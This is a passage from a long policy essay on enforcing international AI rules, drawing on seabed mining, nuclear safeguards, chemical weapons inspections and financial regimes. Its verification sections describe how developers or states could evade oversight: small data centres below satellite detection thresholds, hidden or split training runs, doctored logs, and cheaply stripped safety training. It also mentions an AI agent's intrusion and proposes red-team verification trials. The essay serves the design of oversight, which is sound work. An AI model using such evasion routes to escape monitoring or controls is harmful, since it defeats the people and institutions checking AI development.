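The first such cases began in June 2026. Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a company sponsored by Nauru, has held an exploration contract since 2011. The Authority had opened an inquiry into whether NORI was breaking its obligations, and NORI complained that it did not know the basis for the questions it had to answer. The Chamber issued an interim order in only six weeks, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The judges refused to stop the inquiry but told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions.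 They said they would not substitute their own view for the Authority's on matters within its discretion.

The Security Council offered Kadi nothing like this. An AI developer could sign a contract with an international body, accept inspections and agree in advance to a court's jurisdiction, and the body would have to treat the developer fairly. But the Seabed Authority can offer companies approval to mine the deep seabed, which the convention forbids without it. An AI body would need to offer something equally valuable.

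### The Metals Company's way out

The case also shows how a company can get around such a regime. NORI belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also owns a contractor sponsored by Tonga. The United States never joined the convention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 US law. The Metals Company soon announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission from the US government instead. It had reason to be impatient, because the Authority has still not agreed on rules for commercial mining. blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that another annual session ended without agreement in the summer of 2026.

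The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a faster application process in January 2026, and the subsidiary applied the next day. The subsidiary asked to mine 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, up from 25,000 in its earlier plan, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The area overlaps the zones the subsidiary's sister companies hold under contract with the Authority.

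The Authority has few ways to respond. It cannot give orders to the United States, so it has to work through its own members and contractors, as Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*. It is investigating whether NORI and the Tongan contractor are helping the American subsidiary, but the three are legally separate companies. Judge Kittichaisaree raised the possibility that the group was misusing that separation to evade the treaty, a question the Chamber may decide when it hears the full case. Meanwhile, the Authority has extended NORI's contract by five years, so the group has kept its place in the international regime while it tries to mine outside it.

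The Metals Company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, praised the Chamber as "a vital part of the institutional machinery" (The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026)).

The company has not yet escaped international rules, because it is still waiting for a US permit. On 9 November it said it expected a decision from NOAA by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). That decision concerns certification (Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée*), and an environmental review and the final permit decision would still follow. In September, conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of a separate exploration application, alleging that the agency had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity's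 *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

The convention forbids its members to recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules, so they could also refuse to import the metal or penalise shipping companies that help to mine it. If they do neither, other companies will have good reason to bypass the convention too. Legal 500 reports that three more have already applied for American exploration licences in the same part of the Pacific.

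An AI treaty should therefore bind the whole corporate group. Otherwise a developer could keep a compliant subsidiary under the treaty and run its riskiest experiments through a sister company in a state that never joined.

### How large a fine would have to be

Even a regulator with direct power over a company has to make breaking the rules unprofitable. The simplest test uses the same arithmetic as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about treaties. A fine deters a breach if

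p × F > G

where *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach. The chance of paying is smaller than the chance of getting caught, because the regulator must also prove its case and win any appeal.

The AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at about $13 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could have been at most about $390 million.

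In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave a higher figure, saying that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, an estimate of what a company would earn in a year at its current pace. The AI Act bases the maximum fine on what the company actually earned, so applying 3% to the run rate would overstate it by more than half.

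Suppose OpenAI's sales are running at $20 billion a year and a new model would raise them by 10%, or about $167 million a month. The company could release the model early by skipping a required safety test. With a one in four chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be about $98 million, so skipping the test would pay if it brought the release forward by more than about 18 days. If the fine were certain, the release would have to come more than about ten weeks early.

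This rough calculation makes the breach look more attractive than it is, because it treats extra sales as profit and leaves out legal costs and damage to the company's reputation. But it also assumes the maximum fine, which regulators seldom impose. At the rate of the Commission's July fines on Google, 0.22% of turnover, OpenAI would owe about $29 million.

Fast growth weakens the fine further. If OpenAI's sales tripled to $39 billion in 2026, the $390 million maximum would be only 1% of that year's sales. The Commission could wait until 2027 and base the fine on 2026 sales, but by then the developer would have benefited from the early release for months. A company with little revenue would face a maximum of only €15 million, even if it had raised billions from investors.

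Lawmakers could base the fine on the gain instead. US federal law allows criminal fines of up to twice what the offender gained from the crime. A regulator could also exclude the developer from its market. If the developer's sales were running at $20 billion a year and Europe accounted for a fifth of them, exclusion would cost it $4 billion a year, about ten times the maximum fine. But this threat is less believable than a fine, because European businesses would lose a product they rely on.

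### Published weights

These penalties work only if there is someone to penalise. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it used Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its best model, so people in Italy could still run the model themselves.

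The people who modify published models are hard to regulate as well. In 2023, AI safety researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This spares small businesses from rules meant for large companies, but a person who cheaply removes a model's safeguards has none of a provider's duties under the AI Act.

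A regulator can still put pressure on websites that host models and companies that rent out computing power, but these measures are incomplete because people can share weights directly with each other. Mistral, for example, released a model in December 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network. A rule on dangerous open models therefore has to apply before publication, while one company still holds the only copy.

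### Agents in court

An AI agent has no legal personality, the status that lets a person or company own property, make contracts and be sued. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the European Commission did not adopt it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws ruling out legal personhood for AI.

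A company can try to blame its software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812.

Making the agent a legal person would have helped Air Canada and left Moffatt with a claim against something that had no money. Legal personality would help victims only if the agent had assets. Shipping law offers a precedent. In many countries, a creditor can sue the ship itself and have a court detain it, and the owner usually responds by providing a guarantee. Governments could similarly require developers to register their agents and deposit money to cover harm the agents might cause. This would work for agents whose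 developers obeyed the law, but not for an agent running from copied weights on servers rented under a false name.

For now, a rule can bind an AI system only by binding the people who train it, run it or supply its computers.

### Companies that stay away

A company can also avoid a country's rules by not selling there. Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay news publishers. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Google needed news for its search results much more than Meta needed it for its social networks.

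When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The changes were easy to make, and the Italian market was worth keeping. If a small country demanded a larger concession, such as access to an unreleased model, the company might withdraw its product permanently.

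A country may accept losing a product if the product itself is the danger. If it bans a chatbot for giving children harmful advice and the company leaves, the country is safer, at least from that chatbot. But the company's departure does not protect it from an experimental agent that breaks into its computers from abroad. The departure also leaves the government with less leverage, because the company no longer has local customers or revenue to lose.

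## Can breaches be found and stopped in time?

A government with little leverage over a foreign developer would need other countries to help stop it, and those countries would want evidence that the developer had broken a rule. Governments have the most experience collecting such evidence in nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to make sure that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons.

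### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA checks on all its nuclear material. The procedure has five steps:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of the material, and the government reports them to the IAEA.
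3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
4. If inspectors find a breach, they tell the director general, who tells the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member countries. The board decides whether the state has failed to comply.
5. The board reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

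The accounting in the second step resembles a shop's stocktaking. The IAEA calculates the material unaccounted for:

missing material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal, because some material sticks to pipes and no instrument is perfect. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon quickly. For low-enriched uranium, which takes much more work to turn into a weapon, the goal is a year.

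Inspectors must also check whether a government has left anything out of its declaration, which has been much harder than checking that what it declared is correct. Safeguards are meant to establish that a declaration is both correct and complete, as UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains.

### What the inspectors found and missed

Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre and found nothing wrong with the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council made it open its facilities.

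The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. It was also responding to a hidden reprocessing plant in North Korea, according to NTI, a US non-profit. A state that accepts the protocol must report more of its nuclear activities, including research and the production of enrichment equipment. It must also admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and let them swab surfaces there for particles of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

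In North Korea the inspectors' own measurements exposed the breach. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples showed that it had separated plutonium more than once, so it probably had more than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors examine two suspected waste sites, and the board found it in non-compliance in April 1993. The Security Council asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years, then collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

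That case was unusual. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, lists six states that the IAEA had reported to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's new government revealed its predecessor's breaches, and Libya gave up its programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States. An opposition group exposed Iran, and Syria's suspected reactor became public after Israel bombed it. Routine inspections seldom produced the first evidence of a breach, though they probably deterred some cheating, which nobody can count.

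The board also has some discretion over what counts as a breach. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, complained in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the meaning of non-compliance was still uncertain, and asked why the board had not reported South Korea and Egypt. He called for automatic sanctions in *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea for Safeguarding the Foundations* (2011).

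### Iran since 2002

The IAEA began investigating Iran in 2002, but its board did not report the country to the Security Council until February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The UN imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after Iran's nuclear activities were exposed.

On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation in July. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September. UN sanctions then returned. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, according to the text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian site Tabnak.

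Before the attacks, the IAEA had a fairly precise estimate of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to track that stock for about 18 months, as four Western governments complained (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). The agency said it could no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any of its declared material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

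The IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new measures in the Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

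A register of AI chips, like any inventory, would lose its value once inspectors could no longer check it. Governments might also fear that a rival would use their list of data centres to choose targets, so an AI treaty would probably need its members to promise not to attack one another's declared sites.

### Chemical weapons in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) supervised the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria declared. That removed a large arsenal, but the declaration was incomplete, and government forces used sarin again in 2017. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, compared with the 27 his government had declared.

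Russia protected Syria at the Security Council in November 2017 by vetoing the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW team that had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks. OPCW members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation name them itself. In its first such report, in April 2020, the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after those attacks.

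The convention also has a faster procedure, the challenge inspection, which Wasil and colleagues describe in their case studies of security agreements. Any member can demand an inspection of another with 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. Members have apparently never requested one, perhaps because if inspectors found nothing, the government that asked for the inspection would be embarrassed and could expect a challenge in return. An AI treaty could reduce that problem by letting its inspectors start challenge inspections themselves.

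### What inspectors could count in AI

AI has no material like uranium to weigh, but inspectors could look at chips, data centres, training runs or the behaviour of models.

| What to check | Can outsiders see it? | Can they count it? | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly, through factories and sales records | Yes, one by one | Chips with unknown owners |
| Data centres | Large ones, by satellite and power use | Yes, if large | Small or disguised sites |
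| Training runs | Hardly, without access to the computers | Partly, by the number of operations | Runs hidden in other work or split between sites |
| Model behaviour | Only through tests and logs | No | Abilities that tests fail to reveal, and actions nobody records |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest can be traced too, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them or their memory.

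Companies do not always say where their chips are, so inspectors would also have to find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level.

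That limit is uncomfortably close to what a developer needs. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. The time to reach the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk would therefore be

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above limits that range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could break the lowest limit in a month and would need nearly ten months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the highest limit, even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months, and a site that large is hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing, so a treaty would have to lower its limit over time,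 and satellites would become less useful.

Counting operations is a rough way to measure danger. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used it as a stand-in because they thought AI safety science was too undeveloped to base an agreement on proof that a model is safe. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has a broader aim, which is to have independent checkers confirm what a model can do and whether its developer tested it properly.

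The Medicare case shows why the wider aim matters. OpenAI was a known developer and its training appeared lawful, so Australia could not have learned of the intrusion even from a perfect count of the company's chips. Inspectors would have needed the agent's logs, or evidence that OpenAI was monitoring those logs.

### Methods that exist and methods on paper

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden data centre or training run. A government could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three depend on access to data centres, chip factories and developers. The last two would need chips that report their location or any forbidden use.

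A determined state could get round each of these methods by putting a data centre underground, buying chips through shell companies or doctoring the logs. As a precedent for chips that report on their own use, the paper cites Nvidia graphics cards from 2021 that could detect and limit cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one model, and miners found a general way round it the next year. Chips used to monitor a treaty would have to withstand tampering by a government, which has far more resources than miners.

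*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, much as nuclear inspectors do. A treaty body must check that declared computing is what the developer says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Three of the layers, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, need little new technology. The other three, security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters, need much more research before they could stop a state from cheating.

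People can reveal breaches that instruments miss, though sometimes very late. The Soviet Union began a secret biological weapons programme in 1973 that eventually employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues' case studies. Western governments learned its scale from a scientist who defected in 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who might have found the programme earlier.

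A developer will not want foreign inspectors to see its model weights. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains how inspectors could check a training run without seeing the weights. During the run, trusted hardware records a short digital fingerprint of the code and data. The developer later sends the original code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, but neither side can read the data held there. Computers at the centre confirm that the originals match the fingerprint, test whether the run kept to the rules, and release only the result.

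Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Some of the equipment might take only months to develop. They rated the detection of and response to computing emergencies as impossible to verify in 2025 and only "maybe" possible after five years.

The 2026 studies do not suggest that this equipment is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection, power monitoring and the analysis of trade data as usable now, and proof of training and remote off-switches as still needing research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device to record a cluster's network traffic, but does not cover hidden computers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports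 electrical measurements from an Nvidia H200, with training hidden among other work. This bench test is useful, but a data centre has thousands of chips, and its owner may be trying to deceive inspectors.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals focus more on monitoring known computers than on finding hidden ones. The IAEA had the same priorities before 1991.

### How fast institutions can act

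Even when inspectors find a breach, somebody has to act on it. International institutions have sometimes done so within weeks.

| Procedure | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution 1373, after the attacks of September 2001 | 17 days | Binding duties for every state |
| International Court of Justice order on Ukraine, after Ukraine's application in February 2022 | 18 days | Russia ignored the order to suspend its invasion |
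| AI Office's first requests for information, after its powers began in August 2026 | About 3 weeks | Companies sent information |
| Digital Markets Act fines on Google, after the Commission opened its cases in March 2024 | 28 months | Google changed some practices |
| Google Shopping, an EU competition case, from its opening in 2010 to the final judgment in 2024 | Nearly 14 years | The courts upheld a €2.4 billion fine |

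The fast procedures required little proof. The Security Council wrote general rules, the Court gave a temporary order, and the AI Office asked questions. The Commission took much longer in the Google cases because it had to establish a breach and give the company a chance to answer. The Digital Markets Act later helped by setting out in advance what large platforms must not do. The Commission imposed its fines under that law in about a third of the time it took to impose the Google Shopping fine in 2017.

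AI may change a great deal during even the shorter of those cases. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Several estimates from 2026 suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times during a two-year procedure, so by the end models could handle tasks 64 times as long.

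It is uncertain how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete is doubling. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. Over two years, the faster rate would multiply task length by nearly 300 and the slower one by about 13. METR also says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models beyond 16 hours. The best models had already reached that level by the spring, so it is hard to tell whether the pace has held since then. The danger a model poses also does not necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

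Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer would probably have replaced its model by the end of a two-year investigation. The findings could still justify a fine or compensation, but a regulator that wanted to prevent harm would need to give orders before finishing the case.

### Stopping a breach while it is happening

How quickly a regulator has to act depends on the breach. A large hidden data centre may take a year or more to build, which gives inspectors some chance of finding it before anyone uses it. A training run may last only weeks, so a treaty body could stop one only if it already had the power to do so. An AI agent can break into a server within minutes. Only the developer or the company running the agent's computers could stop it that quickly, ideally through monitoring that cuts the agent's connection automatically. An international inspector could check beforehand that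 this monitoring worked.

Regulators in other industries have acted within days. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the second such crash in less than five months, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the EU the day after, and the United States, which had certified it, on 13 March. All three acted before the investigators had finished. In AI, Italy issued an order against ChatGPT in March 2023, ten days after a data leak from the service.

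Those orders worked because the regulators controlled access to their own airspace or market. Neither China nor the EU could have stopped Boeing from flying test aircraft in the United States, and no foreign government can stop an American training run. A treaty body could stop one only if the United States had agreed in advance to carry out its orders.

An AI treaty could copy these powers from existing institutions:

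- a register of AI chips and the large data centres that hold them, with regular counts, seals and cameras
- challenge inspections at 12 hours' notice, which only a large majority of members can stop
- deadlines for detection that depend on how fast a breach could cause harm, like the IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium
- temporary orders to suspend a training run, which stay in force unless members vote to lift them, as sanctions did under the Iran deal's snapback

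A temporary order could be wrong, and a week's delay might cost a developer tens of millions of dollars. The order should therefore expire within a few weeks unless the inspectors produce evidence of a breach, and the treaty body should compensate a developer that it stopped without good reason.

### A test of verification

Researchers could use experiments to settle much of the dispute over verification. Wasil, Reed and colleagues call for red-team exercises, in which one group tries to break the rules and another tries to catch it, as do Baker and colleagues. The most convincing exercise would involve American and Chinese experts, since their governments would most need to trust the result.

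A trial could start in a working data centre with about 10,000 chips. Over six months, one team would hide forbidden training runs among ordinary commercial work, and inspectors would have to find them without seeing any model weights. The team would also hide a cluster of 1,000 chips somewhere in a cooperating country. Finally, the team would have an experimental agent attempt a harmless break-in on a practice server, without warning the monitoring staff, to see how soon they noticed.

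A reasonable pass mark would be to find nine in ten of the hidden runs before they were half finished. Inspectors would also have to avoid false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. If inspectors checked each one monthly and wrongly reported a breach in 1% of checks, they would make about 40 to 160 false accusations a year, any of which could start a dispute between governments.

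If the inspectors passed, governments could no longer reasonably refuse a treaty on the ground that nobody can check it. If they found the hidden runs but missed the cluster, a treaty could control declared computing but might not detect undeclared computing, the kind of weakness that let Iraq deceive the IAEA. If they missed most of the runs as well, governments would do better to limit a treaty to counting chips and large data centres until the technology improved.

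## Does a regime need every country to take part?

A register of chips and data centres covers only the countries that let inspectors in. A developer that disliked a treaty could build its next data centre outside the member states, perhaps in a country already preparing for large ones. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and satellites can reliably spot sites a hundredth that size.

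People who want every country to take part hope to leave no country where AI developers can avoid the rules. They also think governments will respect rules more if they helped write them. Others would start with the few countries that have AI developers or chip factories, because a small group can agree on stricter rules without waiting for all 193 UN members.

### Depth against breadth

Suppose five countries are negotiating how long outside experts may test a frontier model before its release, and each will reject a rule stricter than its own limit.

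| Country | Longest testing period it accepts | New frontier models a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 weeks | 1 |
| B | 10 weeks | 1 |
| C | 8 weeks | 1 |
| D | 4 weeks | 2 |
| E | 1 week | 5 |

If all five must follow the same rule, it can require only one week of testing per model, or ten weeks in total for the ten models. Without E, the rule can require four weeks for each of five models, or 20 weeks in total. A, B and C alone could agree on eight weeks for each of their three models, or 24 weeks in total. That is the most any single rule can achieve here, but it would leave seven of the ten models untested.

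The best choice depends on the danger. If every week of testing removes about the same amount of risk, the group of three does best. But if one untested model could help someone start a pandemic, a single week of testing for all ten models might be worth more. Economists call this second case a weakest-link problem, because the result depends on the least careful participant. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, since the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it.

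Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict disappears if members may accept different levels. In the example, each country would then test for as long as it was willing, for a total of 43 weeks. The Paris Agreement on climate also lets countries set their own targets. This would be harder with AI, because A's developer would have to wait 12 weeks while a rival in E released its model after one week, and A would probably soon lower its limit.

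Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who warned that high compliance may only mean that treaties are easy to comply with, suggested another solution in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). The states most willing to cooperate would first agree on demanding rules, then admit other states once they were ready to accept those rules. A, B and C would set eight weeks and admit D when it agreed to eight weeks too. But D needs a reason to agree, and three existing regimes provide one in different ways.

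### The Montreal Protocol

Two dozen countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals, so it could not begin without most of the large users.

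The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it followed the treaty's rules. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, had strong commercial reasons to join and did so in 1992.

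The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why a threat to restrict trade with non-members can work even if members hardly ever carry it out. Each country that joins shrinks the market open to outsiders, and once enough have joined, the rest are better off joining too.

Poorer countries also got ten more years to meet the limits, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay the poorer countries' extra costs. The members planned to raise $160 million for its first three years, and $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol, and countries have now phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals it controls.

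The Montreal Protocol had an advantage that an AI treaty would lack, because chemical companies could hope to profit from selling the CFC substitutes they were developing. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, therefore came to support international limits. If a treaty forbade an AI developer's next training run, the developer would have no substitute to sell.

### The Financial Action Task Force

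The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 founded it in 1989 with 16 members. It now has about 40, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, most of them through regional bodies.

The FATF has officials from other countries evaluate each country's laws and how well they work. It cannot fine anyone, but if the officials find serious gaps, it can put the country on its "grey list" while the government carries out an agreed plan. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list and had to complete 34 tasks. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea are on a separate blacklist, and the FATF asks its members to take stronger measures against them. Banks impose much of the penalty by checking payments from listed countries more closely or refusing the business.

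In an International Monetary Fund paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that a grey-listed country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of its economic output. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were more likely to pass adequate laws against terrorist financing, especially if they were closely tied to international markets.

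The pressure has worked less well on the countries that lead the FATF. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails asking incorporation firms to set up a company with a hidden owner. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands asked for proper identification much more often than firms in the United States. In 2016 FATF evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating on company ownership rules, but the FATF did not grey-list it. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from it.

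### The Basel Committee

Central banks from the leading Western economies and Japan set up the Basel Committee in 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. In the 1980s American and British regulators wanted their banks to hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, but feared that those banks would lose customers to Japanese banks, which held less. AI regulators have the same worry about foreign developers.

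The United States and Britain reached their own agreement in January 1987. Foreign banks wanted to do business in New York and London, so their governments had to expect that the two countries might apply the rules to those banks too. Japan and the other members then negotiated, and in July 1988 the committee's 12 countries adopted a common standard. It required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets, or $8 million for an ordinary company loan of $100 million. The standard was never legally binding, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

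Most of the countries that adopted the Basel Accord had no part in writing it, and the rule favoured the countries that did. Banks needed no capital to lend to the government of an OECD member such as Turkey, but they needed capital worth 8% of the loan to lend in foreign currency to the government of Singapore, which was outside the OECD. The Basel Committee admitted China, India, Brazil and several others only in 2009, after a financial crisis that had started in the United States.

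The Basel Committee also struggles when a leading member delays adopting its rules. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the latest Basel rules by a year, partly because it was unclear when the United States would adopt them.

### Who holds the levers in AI

Each of these regimes controlled something that outsiders wanted. In AI it could be advanced chips, cloud computing or customers.

The United States briefly tried to organise the world's access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies buy advanced American chips almost freely. About 120 other countries, including Poland and Switzerland, faced limits, although data centres that met American security standards could get more. The rule kept existing bans on China, Russia and some others. President Trump's administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before most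 of the requirements were due to take effect.

A treaty could decide which countries may buy AI chips by whether they admit inspectors instead of by how close they are to the United States. But withholding chips works slowly, because a country keeps the ones it already has. It also becomes less effective over time, since a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, as China is doing.

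Cloud companies can cut off a customer immediately. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have around 60% of the world cloud market. Cutting off cloud services could therefore be an effective way to enforce a treaty against a small developer abroad, but only if the US government agreed.

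By contrast, other governments control much of the access to customers, because most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad, as Kratsios pointed out. No single government controls enough of it, though, and any that acted alone could lose the platforms while its neighbours kept them.

If the United States and China both joined a treaty, its members would control nearly all the frontier chips and most of the cloud, and could press other countries to join as the Montreal Protocol's members did. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to rely mainly on their customers and on the Dutch and Taiwanese companies in the chip supply chain for leverage. The Basel rules began with a deal between the two countries whose financial markets mattered most. The new US–China channel could give AI a similar start because it brings together the right two governments, but it has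 no common standard yet that others could adopt.

### The vote in the Second Committee

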